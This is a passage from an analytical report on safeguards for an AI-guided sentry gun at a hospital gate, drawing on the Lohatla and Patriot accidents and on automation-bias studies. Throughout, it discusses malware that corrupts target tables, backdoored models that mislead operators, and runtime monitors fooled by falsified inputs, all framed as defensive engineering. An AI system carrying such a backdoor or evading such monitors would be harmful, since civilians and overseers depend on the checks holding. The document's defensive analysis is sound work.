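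Steel stops can limit the direction of fire by keeping the mount from turning beyond the road. If the barrel leaves the permitted arc anyway, a switch on the turning ring cuts the firing circuit.

The 50-metre rule restricts where a target may stand, but machine-gun bullets fly for kilometres. If the gun is 4 metres above level ground, a mechanical stop that keeps the barrel pointing at least 4.6 degrees downwards makes every bullet hit the ground within 50 metres. The stop slightly reduces the robot's reach at the far end of the road, and bullets can still ricochet.

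A ten-round belt limits the worst burst to ten shots before somebody has to reload. In a real attack that may not be enough.

All these limits protect people in the hospital, in the fields beside the road and in the village beyond it, but not a patient who is on the road during an alarm, because the gun is allowed to fire there.

### The Lohatla accident

On 12 October 2007, at the Lohatla training centre in the Northern Cape, a South African anti-aircraft gun swung out of its firing arc and killed members of its own battery. Soldiers had lined up eight twin-barrelled 35-millimetre guns, 20 metres apart, to fire at ground targets 1.5 to 2 kilometres away. The gun at the right-hand end had a stoppage, and technicians repaired it. When firing resumed, it swung left to point along the line and fired a burst from one barrel. In *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, the defence minister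 put the toll at nine dead and 15 injured (Lekota, 2007).

Accounts of the burst differ. Lekota's published statement gives 15 to 20 shots in under a second. The Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports the same number in an eighth of a second, which is hard to believe because one barrel would have to fire at least 120 shots a second. In *Software acquitted*, Engelbrecht (2008) reports eight shells in two seconds.

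People disputed the cause from the start. The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) mentioned early theories of a software glitch. Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on upgrades to South Africa's air-defence artillery in the 1990s, told ITWeb that he couldn't believe the fault was purely mechanical. He had seen a gun go out of control several times during trials, and it eventually knocked down the steel poles and rope that testers had put up to contain it.

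A military board of inquiry and the police concluded that the cause was mechanical. According to Engelbrecht, the connection between the lever that selects hand drive and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Semono (2008) adds in *Lekota* that 10 of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins, and that the manufacturer had not told South Africa about a pin failure in another country. If the eight guns at Lohatla were a random selection from the 48, and the pins had already sheared by then, there was about an 87 per cent chance that at least one of them had the fault.

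The sheared pins make the mechanical explanation more convincing than the software one, but outsiders cannot check it properly. A ministry spokesman told the Mail & Guardian that the government was unlikely to release the whole report, and an opposition party was still demanding its release under a later minister, according to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatla report*.

Lekota said the guns had computerised safety boundaries, but only in electric mode. That day the crews were instead using manual mode, in which they aim the gun and clamp the barrel in place, and the clamp evidently did not hold. Young told Engelbrecht that the end-stops, which physically restrict how far the gun can turn, appeared to have been missing. He said they would have stopped the swing and disconnected the mount's electrical and hydraulic systems.

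He is probably right that they would have saved lives. The neighbouring crews stood at about 90 degrees to the line of fire, so even loose stops at 30 degrees would have kept the barrel off them, provided the stops were strong enough to hold a moving gun, which the poles and rope at the trials were not. A switch that cut the firing circuit when the gun pointed outside the arc would have helped if the stops had broken. A limit of three shots would have prevented most of the burst, but the first shells could still have killed people.

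The Lohatla accident is relevant to the hospital robot because a limit that works in only one mode gives no protection in the others. The robot's stops and switches have to work under manual control, during maintenance and in the first minutes after a repair. No one has reported tampering at Lohatla, and the gun was aimed by hand at fixed targets, so automatic identification played no part.

### A second sensor with its own model

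To protect the patient on the road, the robot needs a second way to identify him. A different team could train a classifier for the thermal camera on its own pictures and run it on a separate computer. The gun could then fire only if both the daylight and thermal channels reported a weapon.

If each channel wrongly permits fire at one unarmed person in 1,000, and the errors are independent, both do so once in 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 presentations. Real errors are rarely independent. Crutches have the outline of a rifle in both visible light and heat, fog affects both cameras, and the two teams may have copied the same mistaken labels. Engineers call one event that defeats several safeguards a common-cause failure. Suppose 5 per cent of each channel's errors are shared in this way. With p for the error rate of one channel and β for the shared fraction, the probability that both are wrong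 is

βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

or about once in 20,000. The table shows what this means at the gate if the robot is always armed. A channel that malware controls permits fire every time.

| Condition of the channels | Both permit fire at an unarmed person | At 480 unarmed arrivals a day |
|---|---|---|
| Only one channel, working normally | 1 in 1,000 | One every two days |
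| Two channels, independent errors | 1 in 1,000,000 | One in nearly six years |
| Two channels, 5% of errors shared | About 1 in 20,000 | One every six weeks |
| Malware controls one of the two | 1 in 1,000 | One every two days |
| Malware controls both | Every time | All 480 |

If two channels share 5 per cent of their errors, adding the second can't reduce false permissions to fire by more than a factor of 20, however accurate it is. Cutting each channel's error rate tenfold reduces the rate at which both wrongly permit firing by only about tenfold, compared with a hundredfold if their errors were independent. Halving the shared fraction nearly halves that joint rate, and may be cheaper than another year of training.

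The figures in the first three rows cover only accidental errors. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) warns that an argument for a system's safety is useful only in its intended context, which includes the faults and threats its makers assumed. An attacker who can reach both channels can cause errors in both at the same time.

The same malware can reach both channels if, for example, one technician carries the USB stick for both. If one release contains both models, somebody who signs a false release corrupts both at once, and the second channel gives no protection. The thermal channel therefore needs its own build system, signing keys and, ideally, technician. This conflicts somewhat with using a single signed list to prevent anyone from mixing files from different releases. Each channel can have its own list, provided neither uses the other's class numbers and they share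 only the final relay.

Requiring a second channel to agree also makes the robot miss more real attackers. If each channel independently recognises 95 per cent of them, both recognise only about 90 per cent. This trade-off seems worthwhile at a gate that human guards also watch.

### How much safety is enough

American weapon programmes rank hazards under MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's system-safety standard, which also covers AI and autonomous weapons, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*. Engineers give each hazard a severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and a probability. An error that kills a patient is catastrophic in severity even if it happens only once in 20,000 times.

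The probability category depends on whether engineers count per person or per year. NDIA slides reproduce example bands from an older edition, in which a probability between one in a million and one in 1,000 is "remote" and one above one in ten is "frequent". One false permission per 20,000 people is remote when counted per person. But if 175,200 unarmed people pass an always-armed gun each year, both channels would wrongly permit fire about nine times a year, which is frequent. If the commander's key keeps the gun live for only five hours a year, about 100 people pass it in that time, and the expected rate falls to one false permission in about 200 years. The key reduces the risk more than the second model does here, at least until malware controls both channels.

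The standard treats software separately because engineers can't count its failures as they count sheared pins. According to other NDIA slides, engineers first judge how much control the software has over the hazard, using five categories that start with "autonomous". The category and the hazard's severity together determine how rigorously they must analyse and test the software. Recognition software that could fire the gun unaided would belong in the top category. An independent interlock should move it to a lower one, which shifts the most demanding analysis and testing from a large neural network to a small circuit board that people can actually analyse.

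None of this gives the probability of an attack, because the attacker chooses when to strike. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), a thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposes using the effectiveness of the safeguards instead of probability. That suits malware better, but effectiveness is also a judgement, and reviewers may disagree about it as easily as about a probability.

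### A monitor that can only forbid

A runtime monitor is a simpler, separate program that watches the main software and overrides it at a set limit. In one common arrangement, the simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the machine, and the monitor switches to a simple, well-tested backup controller before the machine reaches a state from which it could not recover. Unlike an aircraft's backup controller, which has to be able to fly, a gun's only has to hold fire, so the monitor can switch to it at any moment before the shot.

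The monitor, like the guard commander's local settings, should be able to forbid a shot but never to permit one. Malware that fixes M at 1 then makes the robot no more dangerous than it would be without a monitor.

The monitor's inputs matter more than the quality of its code. Suppose it checks that the label is "person with a weapon" and the confidence is above 0.90. If the malware has written that label and a confidence of 0.97, the monitor accepts all 480 unarmed people as targets, even if its code has been mathematically proven correct. To be useful, it needs data from another source. It can measure the barrel angle, count the shots, time the interval since the commander turned the key, and read the distance from its own rangefinder. It can also use that distance and the size of the figure in the image to estimate the figure's height, and reject a "person" 40 centimetres tall. But it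 can't tell a rifle from a crutch without a classifier of its own, which brings back the problem that both classifiers may make the same errors.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed the best-known monitor for armed robots. He called it an ethical governor, after the device that limits the speed of a steam engine. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon, and works in this order:

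1. It compares the situation with a list of prohibitions from the law of war and the mission's rules of engagement. One match blocks the attack.
2. It checks whether at least one active rule requires an attack. If none does, it blocks the attack.
3. It searches through the available weapons and release points for the combination that does the least harm to bystanders, and blocks the attack if even this harm is too great for the target's military importance.

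Arkin's team tried the governor in simulation. In one run, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, the control software proposed an attack, and the governor blocked it because the cemetery counted as a protected cultural site. In another, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a bomb that spared both buildings but might have killed someone in the taxi. The team invented the weapon data and the limits on harm for the demonstration.

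The cemetery rule would have worked even if malware had falsified the soldiers' label, because it depended on their location. Most of the other rules depend on who the target is, and Arkin's team listed accurate identification among its major assumptions. Every rule has an active or inactive setting, so malware with access to that setting could switch off the protection of hospitals without deleting the rule. The design requires two keys to change the permanent rules that come from the law of war, which is sensible if the check runs on hardware the malware can't reach. The governor also chooses weapons and release points, so a corrupted governor could choose a worse release point than the one it received.

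Critics doubt that software can apply the law at all. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) reviewed 45 articles on autonomous weapons and found that attempts to turn rules of engagement and humanitarian law into software had mostly failed because of their complexity. It also found no practical method for imitating the judgement of proportionality, which weighs expected harm to civilians against military advantage. Many of the 45 articles are position papers, so the review is closer to a summary of expert opinion than to a record of failed trials. It still raises a serious objection to the governor's third step, which rates military necessity from one to five and uses a small table to set how much harm each rating can justify.

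Arkin argues that robots may eventually distinguish lawful targets better than soldiers can in the confusion of battle. Even if he is right, his argument covers only robots that work as their owners intended. He told the science writer Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon would use his design.

Software that can only forbid attacks avoids much of the dispute, because a single sufficient reason is enough to forbid an attack, whereas somebody has to judge status, conduct, proportionality and doubt together to permit one lawfully. A rule such as "no fire outside the road" needs no legal judgement at the moment of the shot, though it weakens the defence if it blocks some lawful shots. The critics' point still applies to rules that depend on understanding people. To follow the rule "never fire on someone who is surrendering", the software has to recognise surrender.

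### What the robot does after it stops

After a shot is blocked, the gun is still loaded and malware may still be running. Designers have to choose a fail-safe state, the least harmful condition for the robot to enter when it detects a fault, though every option could hurt someone.

| State | What it is good for | How it can harm people |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire, keep watching | Guards still get pictures and warnings | The gate loses its gun; the pictures may be false |
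| Lower the weapon | People on the road can see that the gun is not aimed at them | A faulty motor may sweep the barrel across them first |
| Return to base | Removes a mobile robot from civilians | It may run people over, follow a false position, or bring the malware and a loaded gun into the base |
| Shut down completely | Stops the malware from acting | Guards lose the cameras; a vehicle may block an ambulance; an aircraft falls |
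| Destroy itself | Keeps the weapon, keys and model from the enemy | The explosion may kill people nearby, and malware that can trigger it has a bomb |

Holding fire is the best of these options for the hospital robot, provided the interlock cuts power to both the trigger and the turning motors. A spring-loaded brake that engages when the power fails would keep the mount still, and the barrel could sink under its own weight onto a rest that points it at the ground. The cameras and loudspeaker can stay on, as long as the guards know that these devices may be unreliable. Self-destruction is unacceptable beside a hospital. It makes more sense for a drone carrying secret keys over empty country, though erasing the keys would achieve most of the same purpose without an explosion.

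An obvious objection is that a protector that stops whenever somebody interferes with it invites interference, such as damage to a file. How serious this is depends on whether faults and attacks come together. Let m be the chance that an alarm means corrupted identification, V the number of people a corrupted robot would kill, a the chance of a real attack while the gun is off, and D the number of deaths the gun would have prevented in that attack. Holding fire saves more lives if

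m × V > a × D

If attacks come once a year at random and the guards need an hour to check the robot, a is 1/8,760. Even if only one alarm in 1,000 reflects real corruption, holding fire is better unless D is at least about nine times V. But if the enemy sets off the alarm to prepare an attack, a is close to 1. With the same share of true alarms, holding fire is then better only if V is at least about 1,000 times D.

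So the objection fails against random faults but is a serious one against a deliberate enemy. The remedy is to reduce D by keeping guards with their own weapons within reach of the gate. They could also take over the robot's gun with a hand control that bypasses the main computer, so that interference removes only the automatic part of the defence. An enemy who set off the alarm would then lose the advantage of surprise, since armed people would be looking down the road within a minute. The objection is right about unattended posts, and a commander who puts a robot at one should not rely on the robot alone.

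### When the link fails

Loss of the radio link is the most common interference an armed robot will face, and the cause is often a hill or a flat battery rather than an attack. The hospital robot's operator sits close enough to control it by cable, but someone could cut the cable.

When the link is lost, no approval can arrive, so H is 0 in the product of conditions. The robot holds fire and the guards take over. Letting the robot decide for itself when it loses contact, as a designer worried about jamming might want, would in effect set H to 1 whenever the link fails. An attacker who had already falsified the label would then only have to cut a cable to remove the operator as well. Losing contact should never give a robot permission it did not have before. Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, semi-autonomous weapons similarly must not choose new targets for themselves when communications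 fail.

A slow link can be more dangerous than a failed one, because an approval to fire may arrive after people have moved. Suppose the operator approves a shot at an armed man, but the message arrives five seconds late and a nurse has walked into the line of fire. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, she has covered 7 metres. If each approval expires after one second, she can have moved only 1.4 metres. The approval should also name one tracked person and lapse if the software loses track of him. The interlock should time the approval on its own clock, because malware could change the main computer's clock.

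Mobile robots need a plan for when the link drops. A ground vehicle can stop, preferably off the road. A drone can circle for a few minutes in case contact returns, then fly to a landing place its operators chose before launch. If the drone relies on satellite positioning, the jammer that cut the link may also have falsified its position. A drone that carries explosives should disarm its fuze before it comes down, because there may be people where it lands.

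## What human approval and a stop command can catch

A patient on the road during an alarm is in an area where the interlock allows the gun to fire. If malware has labelled him as armed and the thermal channel has also misidentified him, operator approval (H) may be the only safeguard left. How well it protects him depends on when the operator is consulted and what she can see.

### Three arrangements

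An operator can approve each attack, which engineers call having a human in the loop. She can also supervise the weapon and veto attacks, which they call having a human on the loop. Or a commander can set the area, target classes and duration, and let the weapon operate within those limits. Militaries have long let some weapons fire without approving each attack. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, lists the Phalanx gun, the Aegis and Patriot air defence systems and Harpy-class loitering munitions among the weapons that can do this under defined conditions.

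| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Corruption the person could notice | Time to notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each attack | No shot | A label that doesn't match the picture; requests about unarmed people; a jump in requests | Until the threat arrives |
| Watches and can veto | The robot fires | The same, if she is looking at that moment | The length of the countdown |
| Only sets the mission | The robot fires | A changed table, threshold or zone | Before launch; afterwards only from the damage |

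At the hospital, an attacker running at 5 metres a second covers the last 50 metres in 10 seconds. A patient walking at 1.4 metres a second takes about 36 seconds, and a man on crutches takes longer, so the operator usually has time to look carefully at the people who most need it.

If malware edits the table the robot uses to select targets, an operator who must approve each shot might receive a request to shoot a woman carrying a baby, and would refuse. An operator with only a veto sees the same request with a countdown, and the robot fires unless she cancels it in time. A commander who only sets the mission will catch the edit if somebody compares the robot's files with the approved copies before launch, but this check won't catch a poisoned model. If the robot's position data is false, an operator who approves each shot may recognise a market on her screen, but the commander won't find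 out until there are casualties.

The difference between approval and veto grows as attention falls. Suppose the operator looks at half of the false requests and rejects nine in ten of those she looks at. The share that ends in a shot is

approval: 0.5 × 0.1 = 5 per cent

veto: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55 per cent

An absent-minded approver mostly makes the robot useless, but an absent-minded supervisor makes it dangerous.

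### What the operator has to see

Imagine a screen that displays only "person with a weapon, 0.97" and two buttons. It looks the same for an attacker and for a mislabelled patient, so the operator has no basis for treating them differently:

P(approve | mislabelled patient) = P(approve | attacker)

If the operator approves 95 per cent of strikes on real attackers, she will also approve 95 per cent of strikes on patients falsely labelled as attackers. Requiring her approval delays the strike and gives people someone to blame, but it protects the patients very little. Better training won't change this, because the screen doesn't show the information she needs to tell the two groups apart.

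The operator needs the raw picture, preferably from a camera wired straight to her terminal, because malware in the recognition software could alter any picture that passes through it. The picture also needs enough detail for her to identify what a person is holding. At 50 metres, a camera with a 40-degree view and an image 1,920 pixels wide covers a width of about 36 metres, so a rifle barrel 2 centimetres thick is about one pixel wide. Narrowing the view to 10 degrees makes the barrel about four pixels wide, which gives her some chance of telling it from a crutch.

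She also needs to see the basis for the label, such as the part of the picture that raised the score, the next most likely class, and the thermal channel's result. If the software marks the crutch as the weapon, she knows where to look. But the explanation comes from the same software that may be compromised, so she should use it to decide what to check, not as evidence that the label is right.

An operator can't detect an edited table from the picture or the reason, because the label is still correct and only the request is wrong. If she is just starting her shift, she might assume that somebody changed the orders overnight. The terminal should therefore keep its own copy of the approved table and show any recent change beside the request, with the time and the signer. A notice that the entry for unarmed people changed at 03:12 is hard to misread. The notice doesn't help against a poisoned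 model, which she has to catch from the picture.

### Experiments on trusting the machine

People can see a situation clearly and still rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies, a tendency called automation bias. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied it among about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

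Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and the time limit was 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied the adviser, whether the advice was correct, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

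Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 per cent for people with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge made people overconfident. But the differences are fairly small, and participants' backgrounds explained little about who changed their answers.

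These rates measure reliance rather than error, because they include people who switched to a correct answer. The task was also very hard for untrained people. They identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. The comparison covered the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough detail to check the advice. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for practice scores, AI background and other differences. The cadets' lower rate is encouraging, but they were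 volunteers, took the test three years after the public did, and had never had to make such a decision in combat. The comparison also can't show that military training caused the difference.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, although the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, which it would be in ordinary service. But if a model had a backdoor, its good test record would mislead operators just as the description misled the cadets.

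Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure is probably too high. With 702 people, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there should be about 1,560 trials in total, and Kahn and colleagues count 1,592. The 45 per cent therefore seems to include people who were already right and kept their answer. Excessive distrust is still a danger. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 after rejecting the Aegis system's correct identification of it as a civilian airliner.

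In both experiments, people gave their own judgement before seeing the advice. A robot's terminal could do the same by showing the picture, asking "armed or unarmed?", and only then displaying the label. Neither experiment tested the reverse order, so the benefit of asking first is a reasonable guess, but it adds only a second or two.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot, an American air defence missile system, can work with either approval or a veto. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked with the system for more than 35 years, explains that in semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it.

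During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* records that the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March when a Patriot shot it down, killing both crew. The battery had mistaken it for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had been following its self-defence rules and that a failure of the Tornado's friend-or-foe signal had contributed.

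Commanders wanted a second look before any further shot, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. According to Hawley, the officer either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

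American Patriot units made 11 engagements in that campaign, and two of them hit friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while the batteries engaged nine enemy missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), so there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. The batteries hit only about one in 20,000 friendly flights, but because enemy missiles were so rare, nearly one engagement in five was a mistake. The hospital gate has the same problem, with one attack a year among some 180,000 arrivals.

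The board found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It called for more operator control. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, adds that tests had already revealed the misclassification problem, but training did not cover it. Operators practised routines instead of judgement, inexperienced soldiers often held key positions, and the organisation's culture encouraged "trusting the system without question". Hawley puts much of the blame on decisions that developers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier, which seems fairer than blaming the crews.

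Hawley also doubts that better crews would solve the whole problem, because people are bad at watching a machine that almost always works. A general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army later taught trainees to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not go as planned.

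Experience doesn't reliably help either. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a study in which experienced pilots were more likely than novices to make errors of omission, such as missing a problem because the automation gave no warning. Organisations have more influence. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compared the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis and concluded that doctrine, training and certification can create or reduce automation bias.

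Nobody tampered with these Patriots, but a false track planted by malware could have looked the same on the crews' screens. The crews had little training in questioning what the screens showed.

### Two hundred false requests

Suppose the hospital robot stays armed around the clock, and malware has edited its table so that it asks permission to shoot unarmed people. At 20 arrivals an hour, it makes 200 false requests in ten hours. If the operator rejects 90 per cent of them, close to the cadets' 92 per cent, she still approves

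200 × (1 − 0.90) = 20

If a compromised robot sends its operator 200 requests to attack civilians, and she has a 99 per cent chance of rejecting each one, she will approve two on average. If her decisions are independent, the chance that she rejects all 200 is 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent. Her mistakes will probably cluster around four in the morning, or in cases where people are carrying crutches or umbrellas that look like rifles.

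The operator is far more useful if her rejections also stop the robot. Suppose she gives a reason each time, and the interlock disarms the gun after she has rejected three requests as "unarmed" within an hour. The expected number of wrong approvals before the third rejection is

3 × 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.33

so the rule cuts the expected number of wrongful shootings from 20 to one-third. It would almost never disarm a healthy robot, which makes such a request about once every two days. Malware that spread out its requests could stay under the limit, so the army should also count rejections over weeks.

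Frequent requests can also lead the operator to answer out of habit. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a medical machine that often halted with obscure errors and required its operators to press P to proceed. They became so used to pressing it that one unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses. At the hospital, the operator would at first get used to refusing, because they refuse nearly all of the 20 ordinary requests a day about armed visitors. In an offensive operation where most nominations are correct, the operator gets used to approving, and a 90 per cent rejection rate looks optimistic.

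### A stop command that works

An operator who suspects tampering needs a stop control that the malware can't block. The stop button should have its own cable to the interlock board and open the firing relay without involving the main computer. A lamp wired to the relay should confirm that it has opened, because malware could display a false "stopped" message.

The F/A-18 shootdown shows why lifting a stop must never cause a shot. Standby kept the launchers from firing but left automatic mode on, so they could fire as soon as standby was lifted. On the hospital robot, a stop should delete every pending request and approval and disarm the gun, so that firing then requires the commander's key and a new approval.

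A mobile robot has to receive the stop command by radio. Each message should carry a code computed from a secret key and a counter, so that nobody without the key can forge a message or replay an old one. The robot should apply the strictest checks to messages that keep it armed, because a forged one could leave a compromised robot able to fire, while a forged stop command only keeps it from firing. For the same reason, the guards' stop button needs no password.

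What the robot does when no signal arrives matters most. The operator could hold down a switch that sends a signed "continue" message every second, and the interlock could cut power after three misses in a row. She would stop the gun by letting go, and it would also stop if she fainted or someone cut the cable. If the radio loses one message in 100 at random, the chance of losing any given three in a row is one in a million, so the chance of a needless stop during a 15-minute alarm of 900 messages is below 0.1 per cent.

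If the operator stops the robot by ending her signal to it, the robot can take up to three seconds to respond, and a machine gun firing ten rounds a second empties a ten-round belt in one second. A separate stop message is faster, but the operator still needs about a second to react, so the command will more often save the second victim than the first.

Guards should test the stop at every change of shift with the gun unloaded. If the stop circuit fails about once in 1,000 days and they test it monthly, a fault goes unnoticed for 15 days on average, so the stop is out of order about 1.5 per cent of the time. Daily tests reduce that to 0.05 per cent.

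An enemy with a jammer can disarm a robot that stops when it loses contact with its operator, or prevent the operator from stopping one that carries on. Better authentication can't solve this, because it protects only the messages that arrive. The choice of default depends on which failure would kill more people. A robot beside a hospital with armed guards should stop when it loses contact. But if a jammer switched off a ship's gun facing incoming missiles, the missiles could sink the ship.

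An enemy might also steal the means of sending a stop. An army with 200 robots wants one command that halts them all in case a software release is corrupted, but anyone who stole that command could disable the robots at 200 gates at once. It makes sense to require two officers for a fleet-wide stop and one guard for a single robot. The stop channel should only be able to stop robots, so that a thief can't use it to move them or change their software.

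### Whether to keep a person in the decision

Some governments are considering giving up human approval for each attack. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine says humans currently initiate actions, and it envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". With such systems, people would move from approving attacks towards vetoing them. The doctrine adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns against over-reliance on AI output and calls for ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

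A Pentagon official, asked about the revision, said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This statement can be consistent with the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the doctrine's passage on autonomy concerns the future. Whether the statement is true also depends on what counts as AI, since the Patriot's automatic mode has selected and struck targets for decades.

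British defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), a June summary of Financial Times reporting. One official argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Semafor also reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts the operator's link.

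Speed and jamming are serious arguments for removing the operator, but they do little to justify it at the hospital gate, where even a running attacker allows about 10 seconds and a cable is hard to jam. The speed argument is stronger for missile defense. Even Hawley, who criticizes the Patriot, accepts that people can't approve every shot against a large salvo of ballistic missiles. But missiles are fairly distinctive targets and carry no civilians.

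The International Committee of the Red Cross takes the opposing view and wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, as well as any whose effects their users cannot adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on targets, area and duration, and supervision that lets a person intervene in time. It argues that the law requires human judgement about the circumstances of each attack, and that someone who activates such a weapon does not know exactly whom or what it will strike, or when. On this view, the hospital robot needs its operator even if nobody tampers with it. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, objects more narrowly that the technology is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Better models could resolve his objection, but they would not resolve the Red Cross's objection to machines that target people.

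Tampering strengthens the case for requiring a person's approval, provided that she can see the road for herself. NDTV reports that several targeting experts hope for automated comparisons with public sources such as Google Maps, which could flag anomalies for a person to review. Such a check might reveal that a supposed barracks is a school, and fatigue wouldn't affect it. Like the runtime monitor, it should be able to block a strike but not to approve one.

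## Testing and legal review before the robot is fielded

The hospital robot now has a signed release, an interlock on its own circuit board, a second sensor and an operator who can see the road. Before anyone loads the gun, people who did not design the robot should test whether these safeguards work, and a lawyer has to decide whether the army may use it.

### The evidence file

A reviewer should ask for a file of evidence and decide in advance which results would keep the robot out of service. An army that sets the pass marks after seeing the scores will be tempted to choose marks the robot has already reached.

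| What the file should contain | What would count as failure |
|---|---|
| A list of hazards and attack routes, with the safeguards against each and a test of every safeguard | A route with no safeguard except the operator's attention; a route that outside testers find and the list lacks |
| The origin of the model, its training data and the target table | A sample nobody can trace; a supplier who won't answer; a tested release whose hash differs from the one on the robot |
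| Error rates on civilians, for each group of people in each setting | A rate above the agreed limit, or too few trials to tell |
| Proof that the interlocks are independent | One fault, key, computer or person that can release two of them |
| An attack exercise by outside testers | One firing signal at a civilian dummy; an alteration that nobody notices in the time allowed |
| A demonstration of the fail-safe state | A gun that stays live, swings across people, or re-arms itself when the power returns |

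*DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense's policy on these weapons, is a good starting point for the hazard list. Its definition of failure includes human error, malfunctions, coding errors, lost communications, cyberattacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing and decoys. The developers then have to name a safeguard for each hazard. The reviewer shouldn't accept "the operator will notice" as the only safeguard, although it could be given for nearly every hazard, because even a careful operator approves some false requests.

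The reviewer should be able to use the record of origin to trace any training picture. American software teams already have to keep part of this record. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, that part belongs in a "software evidence package" comparable to a bill of materials, the list of components in a program. The most important entry is the hash of the release that the testers used. If the robot carries a release with a different hash, the rest of the file does not apply to it.

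Measuring error rates takes the most work. Suppose the reviewer distinguishes six groups (people on crutches, people with stretchers, children, people carrying tools, hospital staff, everyone else) in five settings (day, dusk, night, rain, fog), which makes 30 combinations. Showing an error rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake for each combination, or 90,000 in all. Each trial must also be a different encounter, because a hundred frames of one man on crutches amount to little more than one trial.

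Requiring perfect scores would also reject good robots. A model that mislabels one civilian in 10,000 is ten times better than required, and it has a 74 per cent chance of a perfect score in any one combination but only about a one in 8,000 chance of perfect scores in all 30. If the reviewer raises the trials to 6,300 per combination and allows two mistakes in each, the same model passes all 30 nearly half the time. A robot that fails in one combination may still be usable. If it misidentifies people with stretchers only in fog, the army can keep the gun switched off in fog, provided that something other than the model detects the fog.

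### Testing the interlocks and the fail-safe state

The firing rule has eight conditions (A, C, R, H, P, L, S and M), each either 1 or 0. That gives 2^8 = 256 combinations, and the gun should fire in exactly one. A technician can test them all on an unloaded gun in about 43 minutes, at ten seconds each. Nobody can test a neural network this thoroughly, which is another reason to keep the firing rule outside the network.

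This trial checks the logic but not who can change the values. The reviewer also needs a second list, showing every person, key and computer that can set each condition to 1. When an unarmed patient walks up the road during an alarm, the table (A), the operator (H) and the second classifier (S) should each stop the robot from firing. If one technician's laptop can change all three, they amount to a single safeguard.

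The guards test the fail-safe state by cutting the cable, pulling the power, freezing the main computer and damaging a file, and they do some of these during a simulated burst. Each time, they check that the relay opens and the barrel sinks onto its rest. Then they restore the power. If the gun rearms without the commander's key, the robot fails the test. They should repeat these tests under manual control and right after a repair, because the gun at Lohatla swung out of its arc in those conditions.

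### Letting outsiders attack it

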